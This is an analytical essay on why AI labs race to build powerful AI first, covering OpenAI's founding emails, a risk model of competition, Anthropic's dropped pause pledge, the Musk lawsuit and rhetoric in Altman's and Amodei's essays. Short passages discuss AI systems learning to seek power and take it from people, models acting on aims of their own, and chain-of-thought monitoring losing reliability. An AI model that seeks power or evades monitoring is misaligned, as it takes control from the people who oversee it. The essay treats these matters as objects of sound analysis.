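OpenAI launched in December 2015. In the opening paragraphs they drafted for the announcement, Musk and Altman described a non-profit that would advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" and warned that the pay was low, but didn't mention extinction. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent.

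In private they were gloomier. Musk wrote in a February 2016 email that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought the chance of DeepMind creating such a mind would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. That they were gloomier in private than in public suggests the fear was not only a marketing device.

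The language of higher purpose was still useful to OpenAI. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to make the conversation about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", and added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Altman reported that recruits were laughing off DeepMind's expected counteroffers because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI also raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch.

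Within weeks an acquaintance warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger, and sent him Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). The essay imagines leaders posting bomb-making instructions to every household so that no one country can monopolise atomic weapons. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI drew closer, but that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

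Most of the founders' fear was about who would control AGI. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, but warned that the structure under discussion could give Musk himself "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Altman's later testimony about a "hair-raising" moment in those talks. Altman said the others asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and Musk replied that maybe it should pass to his children.

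A rival could build an AI it cannot control, or it could build an obedient AI and use it to rule the world. A more careful lab helps with the first danger, but the second remains as long as anyone can end up in sole command. OpenAI's four leaders could not agree on how to keep any one of them from gaining that command.

### The promise to stop competing

Brockman saw that OpenAI could end up in the race it had hoped to prevent. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote in January 2018. To address this, the Charter that OpenAI adopted that spring promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the ground that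 advocacy alone would not be enough.

The two commitments are compatible in principle, because OpenAI can stay at the front until someone trustworthy is about to win and then step aside. But OpenAI decides who counts as trustworthy, and its founders had already told each other that the head of their main rival might become a dictator. The promise to step aside was therefore unlikely to apply to that rival, even though it was the lab most likely to beat OpenAI.

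*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the promise. Altman instead expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) points out the omission, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. OpenAI's mission statement has also lost the word "safely", and *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that it shrank to a single sentence in 2024. The loss of a specific promise matters more than these edits, because a mission statement is weak evidence of how a lab behaves.

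OpenAI has also dropped part of its eschatology. It writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to view AGI as a discontinuous moment but no longer does. If AGI arrives in many steps, reaching any one of them first matters less, which weakens the argument for founding a lab to get there first.

### Five premises and a sum

Written out in full, the build-it-first argument has five premises.

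1. Someone will build AI capable of causing a catastrophe, whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely decide how things turn out.
3. We would be more careful, or less hungry for power, than the likely winner.
4. We have a real chance of winning, or of changing what the winner does.
5. Our care would remove more danger than our entry would add.

In 2015 the first premise, that AI was coming anyway, was fairly strong, since Google was already spending heavily and OpenAI could not have stopped it by staying out. But even if AI is inevitable, a new lab can affect when it arrives. Each lab that enters may bring the date forward, and gives the next founder better grounds for calling AI inevitable.

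The second premise can support the opposite conclusion. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, testified that whichever company develops AGI first "would have a very big advantage". According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, he considered the winner-take-all struggle itself a threat to humanity.

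OpenAI's founders have a poor record of judging their own progress on safety. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that OpenAI would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples", inputs altered to fool an AI system, by the end of August, but it did not. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least broadly, within three years. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his 2026 essay *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

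An invented example shows how much the last three premises matter. Suppose that if a rival wins alone, the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent. A new lab that enters has an even chance of winning, but the competition makes both labs hurry, which adds 6 percentage points whoever wins. If *r* is the newcomer's own risk before the added points, the total risk after it enters is

½ × *r* + ½ × 20 + 6 = 16 + *r*/2 percent.

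This is lower than 20 only if *r* is below 8. A newcomer with a risk of 12 percent is much safer than its rival, but its entry still raises the total to 22 percent.

Suppose the newcomer estimates its own risk at 5 percent. It expects the total to fall to 18.5 percent, so it enters. If its real risk is 20 percent, the total is 26 percent. If every lab makes the same mistake, they will all enter and the risk will be 26 percent whoever wins, although each believed it was making the world safer. Labs that enter are also more likely than people in general to make this mistake, because those who judge their own risk to be high tend to stay out.

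More generally, if *p* is the newcomer's chance of winning, *R* the rival's risk and *a* the added risk, entry helps only when

*p* × (*R* − *r*) > *a*.

With *R* at 20 and *a* at 6, even a perfectly safe lab does harm by entering if its chance of winning is below 30 percent. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, made a similar point when he wrote to Musk in 2018 that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it "might in fact be making things worse". That December, Musk put the probability of OpenAI staying relevant without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%", and told its leaders that it needed billions of dollars a year "or forget it". He was wrong about OpenAI's prospects, but on these numbers he was right that a half-hearted competitor is worse than none.

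### Why a race adds risk

The 6 points are made up, but there is a reason to expect a number like that. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that each choose a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that the team's AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team whose capability minus *s* is highest wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

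In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, and its expected gain is then also just under *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected gain is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore the better choice whenever *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *d*/*e*. As long as the lead is smaller than the enmity, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

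Musk's email about "one mind to rule the world" expresses enmity in this sense, since he expected DeepMind's victory to be terrible even if its AI worked. A founder who believes this more strongly has more reason to enter the race, but also makes it more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can raise the risk, as can better information about every team's progress. Teams in their model know exactly how much risk they are taking, so overconfidence like that in the invented example would add further risk.

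### One careful lab after another

People who helped build OpenAI later started three more labs on similar reasoning. Seven former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic in 2021. The company calls its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Musk launched xAI in 2023 and presented it as the maker of a truth-seeking AI that would be safer for people. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026) points out that he did so around the time he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, promising to release no product before a safe superintelligence and to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

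At most one of these labs can be the most careful. A founder who left because they thought their employer had become reckless may still have been right. But OpenAI was itself founded as an alternative to a single feared rival, and within nine years its founders' colleagues had left to build alternatives to it.

### The case for a seat at the frontier

Defenders of the labs can reply that the sum above leaves out influence. A lab that never wins can still publish safety methods that its rivals adopt, set standards and advise governments. If this lowers the rivals' risk by more than the hurry raises it, *a* is negative and entry helps even if the lab is certain to lose. Much of the disagreement about frontier labs is therefore about whether *a* is positive or negative.

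OpenAI has some evidence for its argument. It writes in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." Pachocki's main example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes out before answering. OpenAI understood the method's potential while developing the first models that reason this way, and an outside group without such a model would have had nothing to monitor.

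The same essay contains evidence against the defence. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing" as models improve. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was important for safety to progress faster relative to capability, but Pachocki warns that alignment progress "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence". He calls racing forward at all costs absurd and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Yet he also explains that OpenAI is directing its research towards self-improving AI because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier.

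### "Not a safe AI company"

James O'Sullivan criticized this argument in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025. He considers talk of a coming superintelligence political. He says it draws attention away from the harm AI does now and gives authority over the future to the people building the technology, who present themselves as the ones able to manage it. The founders' emails support his point about authority. In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use the first general AI "for the good of the world" whenever the answer was not obvious. But O'Sullivan's criticism does not refute the argument's first premise, that somebody will build the technology, which could be true even if the founders are self-serving.

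Critics have made a more specific complaint about Anthropic. In 2023 the company committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally and promised regular public reports on risk instead. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

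This is the build-it-first argument again, now used to justify continuing rather than starting. Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But the argument compares a lab only with its rivals, so it sets no point at which the lab should stop. Suppose AI becomes so dangerous that the risk is 60 percent if a rival wins and 40 percent if the careful lab wins. With the same even odds of winning and the same 6 points of added risk, the total risk is 56 percent if the careful lab stays in and 60 percent if it leaves, so it stays in. An agreement under which everyone stops might be far better than either, but a lab can't bring that about alone.

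The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models low-risk. Hubinger had not left, so people who think the risk is high can still disagree about whether to stay.

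In October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio took Coxon's side in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). One objection is that the labs would then employ fewer people who care about safety, which would raise *r* for whoever wins. The appeal makes sense if such people can slow a lab down more by leaving than by arguing from inside, but one person's decision to leave or stay can't establish that.

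In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. *AISN #86* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, so the signatures do not show a shared view that Anthropic should slow down.

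### What the trial settled about motive and effect

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024 for abandoning the non-profit mission, and the case reached a jury in April 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes him saying that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. He also testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports his testimony that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk told the jury that he wanted a *Star Trek* outcome, not a *Terminator* one.

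Musk was a plaintiff with a competing company when he said this. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told his lawyers that, "despite these risks", he was building a company "in the exact same space". She instructed both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so no court has decided what the founders promised or why.

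The emails from before the quarrel are better evidence of motive than the testimony, though both sides chose which ones to publish. They suggest that the fear was real but was not the only motive. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in 2017 that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. Musk wanted majority ownership, and Sutskever and Brockman could not work out why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman. In April 2026 Altman blamed much of the industry's behaviour on a "totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", as quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*.

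The emails contain less about the effects of this language, though they show OpenAI competing for people and machines. Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency", Sutskever wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and Brockman planned to grow from about 40 staff to 900 in four years. None of the published messages describes anyone skipping a safety test because DeepMind was close, and they cannot show what Google would have done if OpenAI had never existed. Google's managers declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but *The New York Times* reported that they were worried about the search business. A competitor with a popular chatbot might have alarmed them just as much even if it had no apocalyptic beliefs about AI.

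Musk testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google at a time when it had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". By May 2026, Google had three well-funded rivals that were planning to sell shares to the public: OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI.

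## The essays of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei

Altman and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, have each published two essays about the future of AI on their personal websites. Their first essays appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2024 and focus on the benefits. Altman's second, from June 2025, is also about the benefits, while Amodei's, from January 2026, is about the dangers. Two academic studies analyse the 2024 essays and disagree about Amodei's.

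### What the essays promise and fear

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) expects AI to bring prosperity that everyone shares. People could each have "a personal AI team, full of virtual experts", and children would have virtual tutors (reprinted in EDRM's *Can AI Really Save the Future?*). He thinks superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days (!)", as Morris (2024) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Two thousand days from the essay's date is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035. He mainly asks society to make computing power cheap and spread the benefits widely. In 2015 he had called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but in this essay he only briefly mentions "extremely high-stakes challenges".

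Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, came out in October. He guesses that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) lists the results Amodei foresees, including cures for most infectious diseases and most mental illness, an end to most cancer, and a doubled lifespan. He writes that economic growth could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within a decade. He also proposes that democracies work together on an "entente strategy" that could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting victory over authoritarian rule.

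All this depends on what Amodei calls "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026, or considerably later. Lockwood, who collects such forecasts in online notes, writes that Amodei "expects superintelligence" by 2026, omitting his uncertainty about the timing.

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return. Altman expects systems that reach novel insights in 2026, perhaps useful robots in 2027, and "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He is calmer elsewhere in the essay, writing that people will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that the singularity "happens bit by bit".

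Altman's plan has two steps. First, developers solve alignment, which means getting AI to act reliably on what people want in the long run. Then everyone gets cheap access to superintelligence, without any one person, company or country controlling too much of it. He does not explain why the takeoff should already be under way before alignment is solved.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears five things. AI might act on aims of its own. Individuals might use it for mass killing, above all with biological weapons. A state or company might use it to seize power. It might put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth. Rapid change might also have effects that nobody foresaw. He sees a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. He calls the risk from misaligned AI "real" and "measurable" but gives no number, and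 he thinks that if humanity acts carefully, its odds are good.

Amodei wants companies to train models to have a stable good character, examine their inner workings and publish what goes wrong. He thinks legislatures should begin with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, and add stricter rules if evidence shows they are needed. He also wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, which he says would give democracies a lead of a few years that they could "spend" on more careful work. He rules out stopping AI development as "fundamentally untenable" because others would continue.

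### Barkett's four operations

Barkett argues that both 2024 essays contain the same four rhetorical operations, even though Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist.

Barkett calls one of these operations self-exemption, which means disowning prophecy and then practising it. Amodei starts his essay by explaining why he has avoided writing about AI's benefits. He doesn't want to sound like a propagandist, and he dislikes leaders who see themselves as "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts that human lifespan will double. Barkett's example from Altman, the sentence about high-stakes challenges, is much weaker, because Altman concedes there that AI has risks but doesn't disown prophecy. On this evidence, only Amodei's essay contains self-exemption.

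Both writers also make AGI seem historically inevitable. Altman traces a path from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this leaves out the companies and investors who chose to make it work. His example from Amodei, that AI will speed us to "where humanity was already headed", is weaker support for the point. That passage describes movement toward democracy and the rule of law, not AGI, and Amodei introduces it with the words "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

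Barkett argues that Altman and Amodei treat each risk they mention as "a speed bump rather than a stop sign". Altman admits that AI will change jobs but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei is more thorough and names five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the supply of data. Barkett grants that this is real analysis, but thinks it mainly makes optimistic guesses look like calculations.

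Finally, the essays make each author's company seem indispensable without presenting it as a business. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Anthropic's name appears only twice in Amodei's. "We" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company. A reader who wants the cures will want someone to build the AI, and each author runs a company that is building it.

Barkett reasons that competitors have every incentive to sound different, so if they still write in the same way, something in their position must cause the similarity. He allows that imitation and shared market pressure may partly explain it. But he chose two essays for their similar genre, audience and date, and concedes that he has no example of a comparable company that writes differently.

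The later essays offer a test, because the same two men wrote them from the same jobs.

| Operation | Altman, 2025 | Amodei, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disowns prophecy, then practises it | no | yes |
| Presents AGI as inevitable | yes | yes, with reasons |
| Absorbs risk into optimism | mostly | no |
| Makes the firm indispensable without showing it as a business | no | no |

In 2025, Altman does not distance himself from prophets, and the closest he comes is "This may sound crazy to say". He remains optimistic despite the loss of "whole classes of jobs" because he expects the world to become much richer, but he also puts alignment first in his plan. He describes OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" and gives credit to "the whole industry, not just OpenAI".

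Amodei repeats the disavowal and then calls AI humanity's "rite of passage", which he imagines playing out on thousands of worlds. He writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor. Barkett complained that other futures "simply do not appear" in the 2024 essays, but in 2026 Amodei does consider a halt and argues against it, which gives readers an argument to dispute.

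The risks Amodei describes also shape what he asks for, including laws and higher taxes on the rich. He refers to Anthropic throughout the essay and mentions that its valuation rose more than sixfold in a year. He also lists AI companies among those who might seize power, which he calls "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. Barkett wants institutions that force such firms to appear as commercial actors, and in this essay Anthropic partly does so voluntarily. The essay is still not disinterested, since the chip controls it recommends would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

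Of the four operations, only inevitability appears in both later essays, so running a leading AI company does not seem to require the other three. Inevitability also has the clearest link to racing, because an executive who thinks nobody can stop AI has less reason to stop building it.

### Counting instead of reading

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tries to answer the old complaint that discourse analysts find what they expect to find. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems. He coded 14 texts from 2017 to 2025 sentence by sentence, two each by seven executives and investors, including the 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei.

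Twelve codes mark sentences that express the doctrine, for example by promising a utopian future or by treating technology as the main driver of progress. Each has an opposite for sentences that contradict it. Ten more codes record how a writer handles a concern about AI, from acknowledging a risk to dismissing it. Pérez-Urbina counts each code per 1,000 words and gives double weight to those he considers central or forceful. Adding up the points for and against the doctrine gives two totals, PRO and ANTI, and from these he calculates two scores:

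adherence = PRO − ANTI

balance = the smaller of PRO and ANTI ÷ (PRO + ANTI)

An adherence score above zero means the text leans towards the doctrine. Balance runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

He illustrates the method with an invented text of 2,000 words. Six sentences treat technology as the driver of progress. That is 3 per 1,000 words, and this code has double weight, so it adds 6 points. Four sentences overvalue efficiency, which is 2 per 1,000 words at single weight, or 2 points. Responses to concerns that reinforce the doctrine add another 2, making PRO 10. Contradictions of the doctrine add 1 point to ANTI and critical responses to concerns add 4, for a total of 5. Adherence is therefore 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5/15, or about 0.33. The text favours the doctrine but includes a reasonable amount of opposing material.

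The scores depend heavily on the weights. Acknowledging a risk counts 1 point against the doctrine, while proposing a technical remedy counts 2 points for it. If a company writes one sentence admitting that its model might help someone make a biological weapon and another describing a filter to prevent this, the two sentences together move the text towards the doctrine, even though the filter may be a good remedy. Pérez-Urbina presents the scores as rough guides to which passages deserve close reading, and they can't support much more than that. He also doesn't report checking whether a second coder would have labelled the sentences the same way.

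The texts vary widely in how strongly they support the doctrine. The investor Marc Andreessen's two are extreme and one-sided in its favour, and *The Intelligence Age* also supports it strongly. Amodei's remarks to a 2023 summit on Anthropic's safety policy and a 2024 article by Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, support it least. Ten of the 14 texts combine a utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. Thirteen acknowledge risks but then manage or justify them in a way that supports the doctrine.

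Pérez-Urbina puts *Machines of Loving Grace* in a milder category, "Benign Techno-Optimism", because Amodei tempers his promises with non-technological remedies and denies that progress is automatic. Barkett thinks these concessions make no difference. They disagree partly because Barkett asks whether an operation occurs at all, while Pérez-Urbina asks how often it occurs. Amodei's 2026 essay somewhat supports the milder reading, because his worries there lead to specific demands on governments and his own company. Pérez-Urbina himself suggests, however, that benign optimism could be a more sophisticated way for the industry to keep control of its own oversight.

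Pérez-Urbina also finds that positions polarised after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The four texts he names as most favourable to the doctrine and the two he names as most opposed all date from late 2023 or later. But ten of his 14 texts date from after the launch, so most extremes would probably fall there anyway. If scores were unrelated to dates, the highest and lowest would both come from those ten about half the time (10/14 × 9/13 = 0.49), and all six named texts would come from them about 7 percent of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but texts by the same author are not independent, and he picked out the six after seeing the scores.

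Comparing each author's texts from before and after ChatGPT's launch would be better evidence, but only two of the seven, Google's Sundar Pichai and the investor Vinod Khosla, have texts from both periods. Both moved from a fairly neutral position to a strongly favourable one. Altman's score also rose sharply, but between July and September 2024, when ChatGPT was already well established.

### Can "we will see" make someone a prophet?

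Lagerkvist and colleagues study tweets, interviews and books rather than the four essays, and they don't use scores. They call what they find "prophetic memory". The idea draws on Astrid Erll's concept of implicit collective memory, meaning patterns that a culture keeps reusing without noticing. On this account, AI leaders unknowingly speak in forms that the Hebrew prophets made familiar, and gain authority from them.

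Some of the evidence consists of very ordinary phrases. Lagerkvist and colleagues cite "we will see" and "it is going to happen", and connect them with two Hebrew titles for a prophet that come from verbs of seeing. One example is a 2022 interview in which Altman expected a serious challenge to Google because of the language models "we'll see in the coming years". In this forecast about search engines, "we'll see" means little more than "there will be". Altman also uses "see" without any prophetic sense when he writes that 2026 "will likely see the arrival" of systems with new insights.

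Lagerkvist and colleagues anticipate the objection and answer that "what makes all the difference is who is saying it". But then their argument rests on the speaker's standing, and the phrase adds nothing. People also listen to a central banker's forecast because of who is speaking. Lagerkvist and colleagues would need a reason to think that audiences hear Altman as a prophet rather than as an expert or a powerful businessman. Asking Altman would not help, since the memory is supposed to be unconscious. A fairer test would be to take forecasts by executives in AI and other industries, hide the names and subject matter, and have biblical scholars judge which are closer to the prophetic books.

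The essays contain better material for their argument. Altman ends *The Gentle Singularity* with "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", which is phrased like a blessing. Amodei writes that humanity's survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul". Both lines do borrow from religious language, but they don't establish that the borrowing gives either man influence.

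Lagerkvist and colleagues end with a biblical test that identifies false prophets by their failed predictions. Altman's guesses are easy to check because he attaches dates to them. His prediction for 2026 already looked good in January, when Amodei reported that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems.

### Amodei against "doomerism"

Amodei also objects to religious ways of talking about AI. His first rule for discussing risk is to avoid "doomerism", the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling. He also uses the word more generally for "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme action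 without the evidence to justify it. He believes this made a backlash certain, and says that by 2025 AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions, even though real danger was closer than before. In a footnote he calls prophecies of salvation unhelpful for basically the same reasons as prophecies of doom.

This combines the claims that doom is not inevitable, that some people who warn of it sound like religious believers, and that their style caused the backlash.

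Amodei argues for the claim about AI later in the essay. In the pessimists' case, as he presents it, an AI trained on many kinds of task learns to seek power in general, because power helps with nearly all of them, and eventually takes it from people. He replies that this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument" for proof, and that it assumes an AI fixated on one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers find that models instead pick up a messier mix of humanlike personas from the text they learn from. He still accepts a weaker version of the worry, that systems which are intelligent, persistent and hard to control might become destructive for a reason nobody predicted, such as an extreme conclusion drawn from something they read about morality.

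The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, liked much of the essay but called this part "a dumb, no good, unhelpful and false narrative". He considers "quasi-religious" an ad hominem attack that lowers the status of anyone more worried than Amodei, and thinks any plain account of powerful AI will sound like science fiction. He also finds the charge hypocritical from the head of a company named Anthropic who opens his essay with a scene from a film about aliens. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the single goal was always just a simplification for explanation, since an AI with a hundred goals would behave just as dangerously. He also repeats a complaint from another critic, Harlan Stewart, that Amodei does not specify which critics he means, which gives him plausible deniability when he misdescribes them.

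Mowshowitz is right about the label. A warning can sound like scripture and be correct, and anyone who wanted to dismiss Amodei's own essay could use the same method. It has all six marks of eschatological framing:

- The turning point is a "rite of passage" for the whole species.
- Powerful AI could be only a year or two away.
- Humanity will either build a "beautiful society" or "succumb to slavery and destruction".
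- Democracies face autocracies.
- "Those closest to the technology" have a duty to tell everyone else the truth.
- A "hugely better world" waits on the other side.

Amodei might answer that, unlike the doomers, he hedges. That is a fair distinction, but it concerns how certain people are, and the word "quasi-religious" obscures it.

The charge that Amodei attacks a straw man is only partly fair. He rejects the idea that something will go wrong "by default", whereas Mowshowitz writes that some AI systems becoming dangerously misaligned is "completely inevitable as a default". So they disagree about what happens if nobody makes a special effort. Mowshowitz expects the humanlike quirks to disappear as systems become more capable, while Amodei distrusts any prediction about AI behaviour from first principles. Evidence about today's models cannot fully settle the dispute, which is about much more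 capable ones.

Neither Mowshowitz nor Pérez-Urbina has much evidence about what caused the backlash. Mowshowitz blames a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and people's habit of treating their survival so far as a refutation of the warnings. Pérez-Urbina found that four of the five texts most dismissive of concerns came after ChatGPT's release, and suggests that they were a reaction to the dominance of safety talk in early 2023. But ten of the 14 texts in the study came after the release, so three or four of the five would be expected to anyway. Executives or investors wrote all five, which fits Mowshowitz's explanation but isn't evidence for it, because the study included no one else.

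The disagreement about style is also about policy. Amodei thinks extreme demands provoke resistance, so he asks for limited rules while the evidence builds up. Mowshowitz thinks mild wording also has a drawback, because it gives a politician who reads about "autonomy risks" instead of "AI takeover" an easy excuse not to listen.

### Hedging, signalling and real readers

A simpler explanation for much of this writing is that people who believe something dramatic but aren't sure of it write "could" and "perhaps", and deal with obvious objections first. Barkett replies that real hedging narrows the claims that follow, and that Amodei's hedging in 2024 did not. He has a point about the numbers. Amodei guesses that AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, but says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same 5 to 10 years, which rules out very little. His 2026 essay comes closer to Barkett's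 standard. Amodei writes that nothing in it is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", and for that reason he asks for transparency laws before stricter ones.

The essays could also be signals to investors and regulators, since talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and talk of curing disease makes regulators friendlier. Barkett considers this reading "not wrong" but incomplete, because he thinks the essays also create the role of humanity's steward, which the executives then fill. It seems hard to decide between the two readings from the texts alone.

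If the essays are signals, their wording should change with the audience and the political mood. Pichai wrote in 2020 that good regulation would consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability", and in 2025 that it should avoid "stymying innovation". What Altman wrote changed sharply in 2024 between a newspaper article and a post on his own site, and Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may come from the occasion rather than a change of mind. Amodei says that Anthropic has kept the same position as political fashions changed, despite warnings that criticising government policy could bring unfavourable treatment. The company's valuation rose sharply in the same year, so its candour did it no obvious harm.

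Costly actions are more informative than essays. Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models, a modest but real sacrifice. But Mowshowitz says Anthropic also used the argument for minimal intervention to oppose SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he considered narrowly targeted.

None of the three studies measures how readers respond. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both say so and leave the question to later research. Lagerkvist and colleagues write that prophetic speech "leads to a change in those addressed", but they did not ask any audience about this.

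Published reactions to Altman's essays varied. The lawyer who annotated *The Intelligence Age* for EDRM admired Altman and thought AI tutors had already arrived. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) objected that AI "still makes things up" and is expensive to run. When Altman announced in 2025 that the takeoff had begun, people argued about it on social media, and Fortune (2025) pointed to new research suggesting he might be right. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thought Altman was trying to reassure people when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

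These are mostly professional commentators, who may be harder to sway than other readers. Many people will not have read the essays. Mowshowitz links to a summary of *The Adolescence of Technology* that has 3 million views. He calls it "slop", and it presents Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. An experiment on the effects of such essays would have to test the summaries too.

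## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a 22-word warning. Altman and Amodei both signed it, more than a year before their first essays. The signers said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them.

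### Why the sentence is so short

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a longer letter. The Center first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the big labs. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message".

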